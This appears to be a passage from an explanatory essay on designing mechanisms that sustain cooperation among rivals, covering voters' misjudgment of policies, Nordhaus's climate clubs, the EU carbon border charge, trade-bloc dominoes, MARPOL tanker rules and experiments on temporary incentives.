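People can also reject a good mechanism because they misjudge its effects. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the two-point fine on defectors would raise everyone's payoff from 1 point to 2. But a voter who expects the others to keep defecting despite the fine expects −1 point from defecting and 0 from cooperating, both worse than the current 1. A voter who expects a share q of the others to cooperate under the fine expects 2q points from cooperating, so the fine looks worthwhile only if q is above one half.

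In the laboratory study *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018), a majority of participants voted against policies that imposed a direct cost but would have helped them escape a social dilemma. Participants also supported policies that offered direct benefits but created a dilemma. They voted this way partly because they underestimated how much a change in the rules would alter other people's behaviour.

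This suggests a reason to prefer some mechanisms over others that would work equally well once in place. Both the fine and the contract make cooperating the best choice, but only the contract looks attractive to a voter who mistakenly expects nobody else to change their behavior. Under the contract, a lone defector gives the cooperator 1.5 points, so this voter should expect to get 1.5 points by cooperating, which is better than the 1 point everyone gets now.

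Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tested reforms based on a similar principle. Participants voted between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would make them better off. A reform resembling a tax on harmful conduct won 27.5% support. Support rose to 41.7% when the researchers added what they call priority incentives, which make a reform appealing even to voters who underestimate how others will respond to it. A reform that relied on those incentives alone won 70%. Most of the difference came from participants who underestimated others' responses.

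Experience may also correct the error. In *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia divided each set of ten participants into two groups of five. Each person had 50 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and earned a better return from contributions in the group they started in. One group began with formal sanctions, which charged each member 15 tokens a round and confiscated 80% of whatever they kept. Sanctions would look bad to someone who assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, because a person who contributed nothing in a group of non-contributors would have 50 tokens without sanctions and −5 with them. But under sanctions a kept token was worth 0.2 and a contributed one 0.45, so everyone had a reason to contribute. Five members contributing everything in their original group would get 97.5 each.

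In half of the sessions, groups could vote on their rules every five rounds, starting in the sixth round, after everyone had seen how both systems performed. By the end, 62% of participants were voting for sanctions. Voting also led more people to stay in their original group. Over the whole experiment, 83% of participants played there when they could vote, compared with less than 73% when they could only move. Average contributions were similar in both cases, but the vote made earnings more equal and helped people whose group would otherwise have emptied. A competitor that is losing members to a better institution can sometimes copy it, which lets the institution spread without driving anyone out.

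### Competition between firms

If groups that cooperate internally outcompete groups that don't, stronger competition between groups should make people more cooperative. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on this in which the lowest-earning groups could no longer play. Contributions to the common project were very high.

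In *The Origins of Human Prosociality* (2018), Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele found that people expressed more trust in others if they worked in firms that faced more competition. Trust also rose in American states where competition had increased and among people who moved to more competitive industries. A laboratory experiment that varied the competition between groups had similar results. They take these results as support for the theory that competition between groups selects for cooperative norms.

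The study is encouraging because firms are real competitors, and Alexander expected fierce competition to destroy such values. But it measures trust, and people can trust others without being trustworthy themselves. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play an investment game. Competition raised trust both within and between groups, but competition within a group made people less trustworthy. Greater trust among a firm's workers also doesn't mean that the firm will cooperate with its rivals, and groups that cooperate better internally may also be better at fighting each other.

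### Three conditions for cooperation to spread

Evolutionary theory describes some simple conditions under which cooperation can survive without anyone choosing it for good reasons. These conditions help show what a mechanism has to change.

Repetition can sustain cooperation if players are likely enough to meet again. Let T be the payoff to a lone defector, R the payoff to mutual cooperation, P the payoff to mutual defection, and w the probability of another round. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If everyone plays this way, a player who always defects does worse than the rest when

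w > (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running dilemma this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. With w at 0.8, two tit-for-tat players can each expect 10 points over the whole relationship, while a constant defector can expect 7 against a tit-for-tat player.

The condition protects cooperation that already exists but doesn't explain how it starts. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat gets 4 points when w is 0.8, while two constant defectors get 5 each. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads only once more than a quarter of the population plays it, which is another adoption threshold. Longer relationships lower the threshold, to about 5% when w is 0.95.

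A mechanism can raise w with long contracts, regular meetings or a membership that is hard to leave. It also has to let members see what their partners did last time. A mechanism cannot do much about a rivalry in which one round decides everything, because a winner that expects to dominate permanently has little reason to fear retaliation.

Cooperation can also spread if cooperators mostly deal with each other. Suppose a cooperator gives up c so that a partner gains b, and let r measure how much more likely cooperators are than defectors to meet a cooperator. At r = 0 everyone meets at random, and at r = 1 cooperators meet only their own kind. Cooperators then do better than defectors when

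rb > c.

Biologists know this as Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who derived it for relatives. In the running dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 point to provide 2, so r has to be above one half. If r is 0.6, cooperators average 0.2 points more than defectors, whether they make up 5% or 95% of the population. A mechanism that raises r above one half therefore has no adoption threshold, which makes raising r especially valuable early on.

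Certification, shared records and the freedom to leave a bad partner all raise r. The founders in Erfurt raised their own r by joining the same community. But a mechanism stops raising r if defectors can follow cooperators in and stay, as they did in Ehrhart and Keser's groups.

On a network, players deal only with their neighbours and sometimes copy those who do well. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, who gains b, and k is the average number of neighbours. In large networks where differences in payoff only slightly affect whom players copy, evolution favours cooperation when

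b/c > k.

If a player can give up 1 point to give a neighbour 5, cooperation can spread where players have four neighbours but not where they have six. The running dilemma fails this test even on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, because b/c is 2 and must exceed k, the number of neighbours. A mechanism can reduce k by organising small, stable circles of partners. For most rivals, this is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because firms that sell to the same customers all affect one another. No organiser can arrange for each of ten such firms to compete with only two others.

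Payments can help with all three conditions because they change T, b or c directly. In the running example, a fine of half a point on anyone who defects against a cooperator lowers the required w from one half to one third.

Choosing partners also fails when everyone shares the benefit of cooperating. The members of a pact could refuse to trade with Mike or share equipment with him, but his water would still be as clean as theirs. To get him to join, they would have to make staying out cost him more than the $299 a month he gains from it.

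## Clubs that put outsiders at a disadvantage

Outsiders are harder to penalize for staying out when they are countries, because no government stands above them and each is free to refuse to sign a treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study what an environmental treaty can achieve when no third party can enforce it. In both models, if many countries share the resource, the treaty does little better than no treaty.

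### Why voluntary treaties stay small

A small example shows where this limit comes from. Ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. A country that considers only itself cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. If all ten do this, each gets a net benefit of 9.5. If they instead choose what is best for the group, each cuts 10 units and gets 50.

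Suppose some of them sign a treaty and each cut the amount that is best for the members as a group. With two members that is 2 units each, with three it is 3 each, and so on, while outsiders still cut 1. If a member leaves, the others adjust their cuts to suit the smaller group.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
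| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Two countries have reason to stay in a treaty together, and in a treaty of three, each member does equally well by staying or leaving. Any larger treaty collapses, because a country that leaves saves most of its own costs and still benefits from nearly all the cuts that the others make. This limit is the same even with a hundred countries, so the share of countries that a stable treaty can cover shrinks as their number grows.

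In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls this the small coalition paradox. He describes voluntary coalitions as either small or shallow, meaning that they attract many members only by requiring little of them. In the example, a treaty that required 2 units from each of the ten countries would give each country 18 points. A country that left would gain only half a point if the others kept to their 2 units. If the treaty required 10 units from each, a country would gain 40.5 points by leaving.

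An outsider penalty can reverse this incentive. Suppose the treaty asks for a fixed 4 units, and each member also lowers every outsider's payoff by 1 point. Before counting the penalty, an outsider would lose a net 4.5 points by joining, so it is better off joining once there are five members, who together take 5 points from anyone still outside. When all ten have joined, each gets 32 points and nobody is penalized. But the same penalty could not sustain a treaty that asked for 10 units, because even the last outsider would lose only 9 points by staying out, compared with a net 40.5 by joining.

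The members need a penalty that does not also hurt them. If they punished an outsider by polluting more, the pollution would harm them too. Nordhaus therefore looks for what he calls an external penalty, one that comes from another relationship, usually trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members, for example.

### Nordhaus's climate club

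Each member of Nordhaus's proposed club would keep its domestic carbon price, the amount polluters pay to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, at or above an agreed target. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however cleanly the goods were made. Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of the world economy with fifteen regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India.

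A club is stable in this model if no group of regions, of any size, could gain by changing status together. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 clubs, and checking each one against all the others would take about a billion comparisons. Nordhaus's program instead starts with one club, picks a random group of regions, and switches their status, so that members leave and outsiders join. If every region in the group gains, the program keeps the switch and tries another group. It usually finds a stable club within 100 tries, though he ran it for up to 50,000 to check.

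In his example of a single decision, the target price is $25 a tonne and all the other high-income countries are already in the club. The table shows what the United States would gain or lose, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total with no tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
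| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is one. Most of the difference comes from the tariffs it would charge others, because foreign sellers bear part of a large importer's tariff by lowering their prices. But the $15.6 billion loss it would avoid is enough by itself to make joining worthwhile.

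Nordhaus ran the model with four target prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. These are some of the results.

| Target carbon price | Tariff | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | no stable club, about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | no stable club, about 4 on average |

In Nordhaus's model, no country joins the club if there is no penalty for staying out. He also started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no such penalty. Every run ended with no coalition.

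A small tariff is enough to get every region to join a club with a low target carbon price. At a target of $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff does not bring every region in, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target while the cost of facing the tariff stays the same. As regions leave, the tariff also covers less of the outsiders' trade. At medium tariff rates, a club that aims for $100 produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that aims for $50. With full participation, a $25 price would cut emissions by only 18%, and a $50 price by 36%.

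The model allows no payments between members, although payments were among the most useful tools for changing the payoffs in smaller games. Payments can lead to endless renegotiation, and a single carbon price leaves less to renegotiate. Nordhaus illustrates the danger with three regions that decide by majority how to split a gain of 300. They might agree on 100 each, but two of them could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on without end.

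### Whether the penalty would hold

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. An outsider has no reason to join if it expects the members to back down. Nordhaus answers that members would want to charge his tariff because it benefits them. According to his model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a club with a 2% tariff even if it were the only member.

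This answer depends on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that countries would first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but countries that expect to face the tariffs may refuse. If a tariff benefits the country that imposes it, that country also has reason to impose one without joining a climate club, and its trading partners have the same reason to impose one in return.

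Retaliation makes the club much harder to start. Suppose joining costs a small country 1 point, and tariffs from the whole world would cost it 4. If the harm from members' tariffs is proportional to their share of world trade, and outsiders don't retaliate, the country gains by joining once members account for more than 25% of trade. If outsiders impose the same tariffs on members, a country that joins avoids the members' tariffs but faces the outsiders'. It then gains by joining only once members account for more than 62.5% of world trade.

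Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude from simple theory that linking trade to a public good produces a coordination game at best. The running example, the stag hunt, is one such game, so even a successful linkage could leave everyone waiting for others to move first. Nordhaus's club avoids that problem because the first member profits from its tariffs immediately. If retaliation cancels that profit, the founders need to start with a large share of world trade. Nordhaus himself urges caution because of the danger to the open trading system.

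A penalty that works can also force people to accept terms they dislike. Nordhaus estimates that if climate damage worldwide came to $25 a tonne, the European Union would choose a carbon price of $38 for the club and South Africa would choose $9. South Africa's economy produces a lot of carbon for its size, so it must either make expensive emissions cuts or pay the tariffs. It is one of only two regions that often end up worse off than with no club. Across all forty versions of the club with a tariff, regions end up worse off in about 12% of cases.

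According to Nordhaus, every region, including South Africa, would prefer a club with a modest target to no cooperation, because it would suffer less climate damage. He would also exempt countries below some level of income per person. But the founders choose both the target and the exemptions, and a country can be better off inside a club than outside it, yet worse off than if the club had never existed. In the adoption model, too, a mechanism that left everyone poorer spread when the penalty was strong enough.

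### The European Union's carbon border charge

The European Union already charges for the carbon emitted in making some of its imports, though its aim and method differ from Nordhaus's. Many EU factories must hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments gave heavy industry many of these permits free, to protect it from competitors in countries with lower carbon costs. The EU created the import charge, called the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), to replace those free permits (Neder 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*).

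After a trial period of reporting, the full rules took effect on 1 January 2026. They cover iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from producing their goods, at a price tied to the price of EU permits. The cost starts low and rises as European producers lose their free permits, which the original law phases out by 2034. Importers will buy their first certificates in February 2027, for goods imported in 2026.

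Importers owe less if the producer has already paid for its carbon at home. Suppose the free permits are gone, a certificate costs €80, and making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the steelmaker has paid its own government €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes €100. The total is €160 either way, but in the second case €60 of it stays in the exporting country.

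SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that a foreign scheme must cover goods sold at home as well as exports, and that importers must subtract free permits, refunds and other compensation from the price they claim. A government therefore can't secure the deduction by taxing only the steel that goes to Europe, or by charging a carbon price and refunding it. If a country sends a fifth of its steel to the EU, it has to collect €240 on steel sold elsewhere for every €60 it keeps from the European trade. Its government keeps the €240 too, but its steelmakers may lose sales to rivals that pay nothing for carbon.

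The incentive is strongest for countries that sell a lot to Europe, such as Turkey. Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued the rules for a carbon market in August 2026. Factories that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year will have to trade permits. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), a guide by the Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, describes the law and the rules as part of Turkey's response to the EU's green policies.

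It is hard to say how much of this Turkey would have done anyway, since it also has a target of reaching net zero emissions by 2053. The EU also recognises carbon pricing in China, India, South Korea and Britain, but that does not show that the border charge led those countries to adopt it. South Korea opened its carbon market in 2015, years before the EU proposed the charge. China opened one for power stations in 2021 and extended it to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. The EU charge covers those three industries, but they are also among China's largest sources of emissions. Because other things changed too, the timing of new laws is not enough to isolate the charge's effect. A convincing estimate would compare countries that sell a lot of these goods to Europe with similar countries that sell them elsewhere.

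Norway and Iceland will apply the EU's carbon border charge at their own borders from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*. Both countries already took part in the EU's carbon market, and their exports to the EU were already exempt, so their decision extends the area the charge protects without bringing in any country that had been free-riding.

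Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to do little to increase participation, because they cover only the carbon in traded goods. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a foreign charge on that electricity would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. The EU designed its measure mainly for purposes other than recruiting members. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists these as preventing carbon leakage (the movement of polluting production to countries with weaker rules) and promoting decarbonisation worldwide.

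Exporters can also avoid part of the charge without polluting less. Suppose a company has two steel mills of equal size, one emitting 1 tonne of carbon for each tonne of steel and the other 3. If it sells half its steel to Europe, it can send everything from the cleaner mill there and the rest elsewhere. This halves its European carbon bill compared with sending an equal mix, but total emissions stay the same. Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* describes a proposal by EU governments to make importers of high-risk goods show that this has not happened. A manufacturer could also avoid the charge by turning its steel into furniture, which the original rules did not cover.

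In December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to close some of these gaps. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the charge will extend to 417 kinds of goods containing a lot of steel or aluminium from January 2028, and that the European Commission will have more power to act against abuse. Both sides must still formally adopt the agreement.

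The same agreement sets out how the EU can temporarily exempt goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm its own market. This could make the penalty less credible because, unlike the tariff in Nordhaus's model, the charge raises the price of steel for European builders and of fertiliser for European farmers, and both groups can vote. Members might suspend the charge when prices rise, and an exporter who expects that has less reason to cut emissions.

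Large outsiders can also weaken the charge by putting pressure on the EU. In an August 2025 trade statement with the United States, the European Commission promised to work towards more flexibility in applying the charge, after the United States raised concerns about smaller businesses. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization the same year. A poor country that depends on selling one metal to Europe has much less to bargain with, and the 2023 law has no exemption for low-income countries like the one Nordhaus proposed. It does exempt small importers. SteelOrbis' *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027* gives the limit as 50 tonnes a year for metals, cement and fertilisers together.

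### Trade blocs as dominoes

Trade agreements have a longer record as clubs. When two countries remove tariffs on each other's goods, exporters in a third country lose sales in both markets to firms that no longer pay the tariff, an effect economists call trade diversion. Those exporters then press their own government for an agreement. If it signs one, exporters in countries still outside have even more to lose. Richard Baldwin proposed this domino theory in 1993 to explain why governments often rush into agreements they had previously shunned.

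In a hypothetical group of ten countries that trade equally with one another, two form a bloc. An outsider loses 1 point for each member, because members give one another trade preferences. The other eight governments face different amounts of opposition at home, so one would lose 1.5 points by joining, the next 2.5, and so on up to 8.5. At first only the country that would lose 1.5 points wants to join, because it loses 2 by staying out. Once it has joined, each outsider loses 3, which persuades the country that would lose 2.5 by joining. This continues until all ten are members, although seven of the eight outsiders would at first have lost more by joining than by staying out.

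The chain is easy to break. If the country with a cost of 4.5 faced a cost of 6 instead, the bloc would stop at five members, because staying out would cost 5 and joining would cost every remaining country more than that. An organiser could then pay that country to join, and the rest would follow.

Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, tested the theory. They used a model of the domino effect to build an index of how "contagious" each agreement should be for countries outside it. The index helped to explain which countries signed agreements, even after they accounted for political, economic and geographical influences and other ways one country's agreements might affect another's. The result held across different samples and statistical methods. Two years earlier, Peter Egger and Mario Larch had also found that existing agreements make new ones more likely,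 especially between countries close to them.

These studies are observational, and neighbouring countries may sign agreements in the same years because they share a new enthusiasm for trade. An index of predicted harm to exporters is a better test than a count of agreements, but it cannot completely rule out such explanations.

Baldwin and Jaimovich's *Contagious FTAs* describes the domino theory, in which excluded countries seek new agreements to make up for the new discrimination. They can join the original bloc or make agreements elsewhere. After six countries founded the European Economic Community, seven others, including Britain, set up the European Free Trade Association in 1960. Britain and Denmark left it for the larger bloc in 1973, and Portugal, Austria, Sweden and Finland followed later. Norway and Iceland stayed in the smaller association but accepted many of the larger bloc's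 rules in return for access to its market, which is how the carbon border charge came to apply to them.

The rival club lost most of its members because its market was smaller. If the United States and China both stayed outside a climate club, the outside market would matter much more. Joining a trade bloc also gives members cheaper access to other markets immediately, which helps to outweigh opposition at home. A climate club has to use the same advantage to compensate members for cutting emissions, which each would rather leave to others.

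### Tankers and ports

Barrett argues that climate negotiators have repeatedly treated their problem as a prisoner's dilemma and relied on voluntary contributions. He thinks the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, so negotiators should look for rules that countries and companies will want to follow once enough others do. One of his examples is the set of rules for oil tankers in MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships.

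After unloading, oil tankers used to fill their cargo tanks with seawater for balance. Before loading more oil, they pumped the water back into the sea, along with the oil left in the tanks. A 1954 treaty limited these discharges, especially near coasts. But a captain could break the limits at night with no inspector for hundreds of miles, and punishing him was mostly up to the country where the ship was registered. That country often had little coast at risk and could lose business if ships moved to a more lenient register. Adding more members to the treaty did little to increase a captain's chance of being caught.

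MARPOL, which countries agreed to in 1973 and revised in 1978, kept limits on discharges but also required many new tankers to have separate tanks for seawater that never held oil. Inspectors could see whether a ship had these tanks, and ports could detain or turn away ships that broke the rules. Ronald Mitchell compared the two approaches in 1994 and found that operators had often ignored the discharge limits, while nearly all the owners who had to install the equipment did so.

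The number of participating ports matters because a tanker earns money only where it can load and unload. Suppose the equipment costs an owner 10 points a year, and access to every port is worth 40. If ports that handle a fifth of the trade require the equipment, an owner loses 8 by ignoring the rule and keeps the old tanks. If the share is a third, the owner loses more than 13 by ignoring it, so even an owner who doesn't care about the sea or expect to be prosecuted installs the new ones.

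A similar change happens among the ports. A country that bars unequipped tankers while most of the fleet is unequipped may have trouble getting oil. Once most ships have the equipment, it can adopt the rule and lose almost nothing. Countries and shipowners could therefore wait for each other indefinitely, so MARPOL's designers included a trigger to prevent this. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least fifteen countries that together had half the world's merchant shipping tonnage, and it did so in 1983. The trigger was only a rough guide to whether the rule had passed its threshold, because it counted ships registered in those countries, while owners cared most about access to those countries' ports.

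An owner can still send the equipped ships to strict ports and the others elsewhere, much as a steelmaker can divide its output between Europe and the rest of the world. But each port that adopts the rule leaves the unequipped ships fewer places to go, and a tanker built to last for decades is a bad investment if it may soon have nowhere to unload. A rival group of lenient ports would have needed large oil importers as members, and many of the largest had their own coasts to protect.

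Owners can still pass the cost of the equipment on to anyone who buys oil, including buyers in countries that had no part in setting the standard. But that cost is small compared with the price of a cargo, and the same ship can then serve every port. Carbon emissions are much harder to control through access to foreign ports, because a tanker needs that access to do its job and a power station that supplies its own country does not.

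## When a change of incentives lasts

The effects that outlast a mechanism depend on what it changed while it was running. If ports stopped requiring separate seawater tanks, owners would be very unlikely to remove them from existing tankers, but many might order their next ship without them.

Some mechanisms change incentives only while they are in place. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, defecting becomes the best choice again as soon as the two-point fine on defectors ends. Other mechanisms move the players to a new equilibrium that can last after the mechanism is removed. In the running stag hunt example, a sponsor can withdraw its guarantee once both players are cooperating, because neither would then gain by defecting.

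The deepest change is to the players' interests, meaning what they stand to gain or what they want. Suppose that while the fine was in force, both players in the prisoner's dilemma bought equipment that gives each of them 1.5 more points for cooperating. Even without the fine, each player would now score higher by cooperating, getting 3.5 points rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other defects.

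A new equilibrium is more fragile than a change of interests. If a rumour leaves each player in the stag hunt only 70% sure that the other will cooperate, both go back to defecting. The players with the new equipment, by contrast, would keep cooperating even if they expected everyone else to stop.

### Switching the mechanism off

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tests whether temporary incentives can move players to a new equilibrium that lasts after the incentives end. Two simple learning programs played the same game 4,000 times. Each started out cooperating a quarter of the time and adjusted that probability in whichever direction raised its own score. A third program, the planning agent, observed their moves and could add up to 3 points to either player's score or subtract up to 3. It chose these rewards and punishments to raise the players' combined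 score, by calculating how they would affect each player's next adjustment. The researchers then switched the planning agent off, and the players continued for another 4,000 games.

The payoffs differed a little from those in the running examples. In every game, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5 in chicken and 2 in the stag hunt, while the cooperator got 0, 2 and 0 respectively. The table shows the probability that both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

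| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planning agent | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planning agent | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more games without it | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' combined score rose from about 2 to almost 6, the most they could get by cooperating, and then fell back to 2.6. In the stag hunt, they kept cooperating because a player who defected against a reliable partner would have lost a point. They needed help to reach cooperation, because cooperating in this game is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than half the time, and both players started out cooperating a quarter of the time. The results in chicken varied widely from run to run.

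In the prisoner's dilemma, the planning agent's rewards and punishments fell towards zero even though cooperation still depended on the agent. It began by rewarding cooperation, which was rare, and later switched to punishing defection. By then few players defected, so it had little to punish. Someone who looked only at the amounts it handed out might have concluded that the players had learned to cooperate and removed the agent, and cooperation would have collapsed.

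Rivals who set up their own mechanism may have no outside money for rewards. When Baumann and colleagues let the planning agent only move points from one player to the other, mutual cooperation still reached 91% in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it averaged 69% and varied widely between runs. They suggest that the stag hunt requires making mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive, which transfers between the two players cannot do. When the planning agent had to estimate the effects of its payments from the players' results, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped to 61%, and the average payment was more than four times as large.

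These players learned only from their scores and never looked ahead, but people who know when a subsidy will end can start preparing to defect before it does.

### Incentives that weaken as they succeed

A mechanism's effect on incentives can also weaken while the mechanism is still running. *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) analyses a group whose members all play a prisoner's dilemma with one another. An outsider divides a fixed reward equally among those who cooperate, so each cooperator's share shrinks as more people cooperate.

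In a group of eleven players with the running payoffs, each plays against ten others. Defecting earns 1 point more in every pairing, so a cooperator gives up 10 points in total. If cooperators split a reward of 50 equally, a lone cooperator gets all of it, and five get 10 each, which just offsets what they give up. A sixth would reduce each share to 8.3, so cooperation stops at five. Keeping all eleven cooperating would take a reward of 110.

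Cooperation is easier to sustain when exploiting a cooperator is less tempting. Suppose a lone defector gets 2.2 points instead of 3. A player who cooperates still gives up 10 points if nobody else does, but only 2 if all ten others do. A total reward of 37 now brings in all eleven players one at a time, because at every stage the next player gains by joining. The outsider can then cut the reward to 22 without losing anyone. If the reward falls to 21, one player leaves, which increases the loss from cooperating for the rest, and players keep leaving until only two cooperators remain.

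Cuesta and colleagues show that this pattern is general when the temptation to exploit a cooperator is less than half as large as the loss from cooperating with a defector. The organiser may then need a large reward to establish cooperation, but can later reduce it, though never to zero. Cutting a subsidy gradually to see what happens is risky because cooperation can hold steady until it almost completely collapses.

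Success can also revive the temptation to defect, as when vaccination makes a disease so rare that parents see less reason to vaccinate. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of feedback by letting a shared resource alter the payoffs.

Their simplest version is easy to follow with the running numbers. Let n measure the resource, from 0 when it is depleted to 1 when it is full. With a full resource, people face the running prisoner's dilemma, and defectors are 1 point ahead. With a depleted one, the payoffs to the two choices swap, and cooperators are 1 point ahead. In between, the cooperators' lead is

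1 − 2n.

Suppose also that cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors run it down, so it recovers whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

When cooperators are few and n is 0.2, they score 0.6 points more than defectors, so they become more common. Once they exceed one third of the population, the resource begins to recover. When n passes one half, defectors score higher and start to spread. The resource keeps improving until the cooperators' share drops below one third, then runs down again. When n falls below one half, cooperators score higher again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

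With less symmetrical payoffs, the swings either grow until the population alternates between nearly all cooperators and nearly all defectors, or die away into a steady mixture of the two. Weitz and colleagues found that how fast the resource changes does not affect which of these happens. The swings die away if, when the resource is depleted, people surrounded by defectors gain enough by cooperating. If the depleted state is a stag hunt instead, everyone eventually defects, because each recovery of the resource brings back the temptation to defect, and the population then gets stuck defecting with the resource depleted.

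In Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, Weitz says that a small group of cooperators can change conditions for everyone's benefit. In his model, they can do so only if people already benefit from cooperating when conditions are bad. A mechanism could create that benefit by paying people who cooperate in a crisis while others do not.

### Making the better game depend on cooperation

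In Weitz's model, defectors can enjoy a full resource until the population as a whole has run it down. Cooperation is much easier to sustain if defectors quickly lose access to the higher payoffs themselves. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) studied players who meet repeatedly and whose choices in one round determine the payoffs available in the next.

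In their two-player example, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point, and the partner gains 2 points in the good state or 1.2 in the poor state. The next round is in the good state if both players cooperate and in the poor state otherwise. Suppose both follow the win-stay, lose-shift rule, so each cooperates if the two made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. The table compares what a player earns by cheating once in the good state with what it earns by not cheating.

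| Round | No cheating | Cheating in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3 | 2.2 |

The cheat gains a point at first. Both players then defect in round 2 and earn nothing. They cooperate again in round 3, but in the poor state, where each earns only 0.2. If the good state had been permanent, each would have earned 1 in round 3, and the cheat would have broken even. The whole deterrent in this example therefore comes from the threat of losing the better game.

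In general, let b₁ and b₂ be the benefits that cooperating gives a partner in the good and poor states, and c its cost. A player who doesn't cheat gets 3(b₁ − c) over the three rounds, and one who does gets b₁ + b₂ − c. Not cheating is at least as good if

2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

This condition is easier to meet when the poor state is worse. In simulations where players copied successful strategies, nearly everyone came to cooperate when the state could change, even though there was little cooperation when it was fixed at either one.

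Players cooperated most when defection had quick consequences. In a four-player version, they cooperated 90% of the time if any defection immediately wiped out the benefits of cooperating, 77% if the benefits shrank gradually, and 68% if the damage came only after more players had defected. If defection had no effect on the benefits, they cooperated only 15% of the time. It is less clear whether players should know which state they are in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) found some games in which cooperation needs precise information about the state and others in which it is most common without any.

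The fish farmers' lake is a poor candidate for this approach, because one farm's waste costs each of the others only $1 a month. But the farms could create something that depends on everyone's conduct, such as a shared quality label that they all lose for a month if any member switches off its filter. The group would have to be small, because among a thousand farms somebody would always have a filter off.

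### Players who change the game

The players themselves may also have reason to alter the payoffs. In *The Evolution of Payoff Matrices*, Akçay and Roughgarden (2011) found that mutants who reward their partners for cooperating can invade a population playing a prisoner's dilemma.

The running example shows why, although it is simpler than their genetic model. Suppose a mutant gives its partner 1.2 points whenever the partner cooperates. Like the player in the earlier example who paid her partner to cooperate while she defected, the mutant does better against an ordinary partner, netting 1.8 points instead of 1. If two mutants meet, each has reason to cooperate, and the payments cancel out. A player's own earnings are then:

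| | Partner gives rewards | Partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives rewards | 2 | 1.8 |
| Doesn't | 1.2 | 1 |

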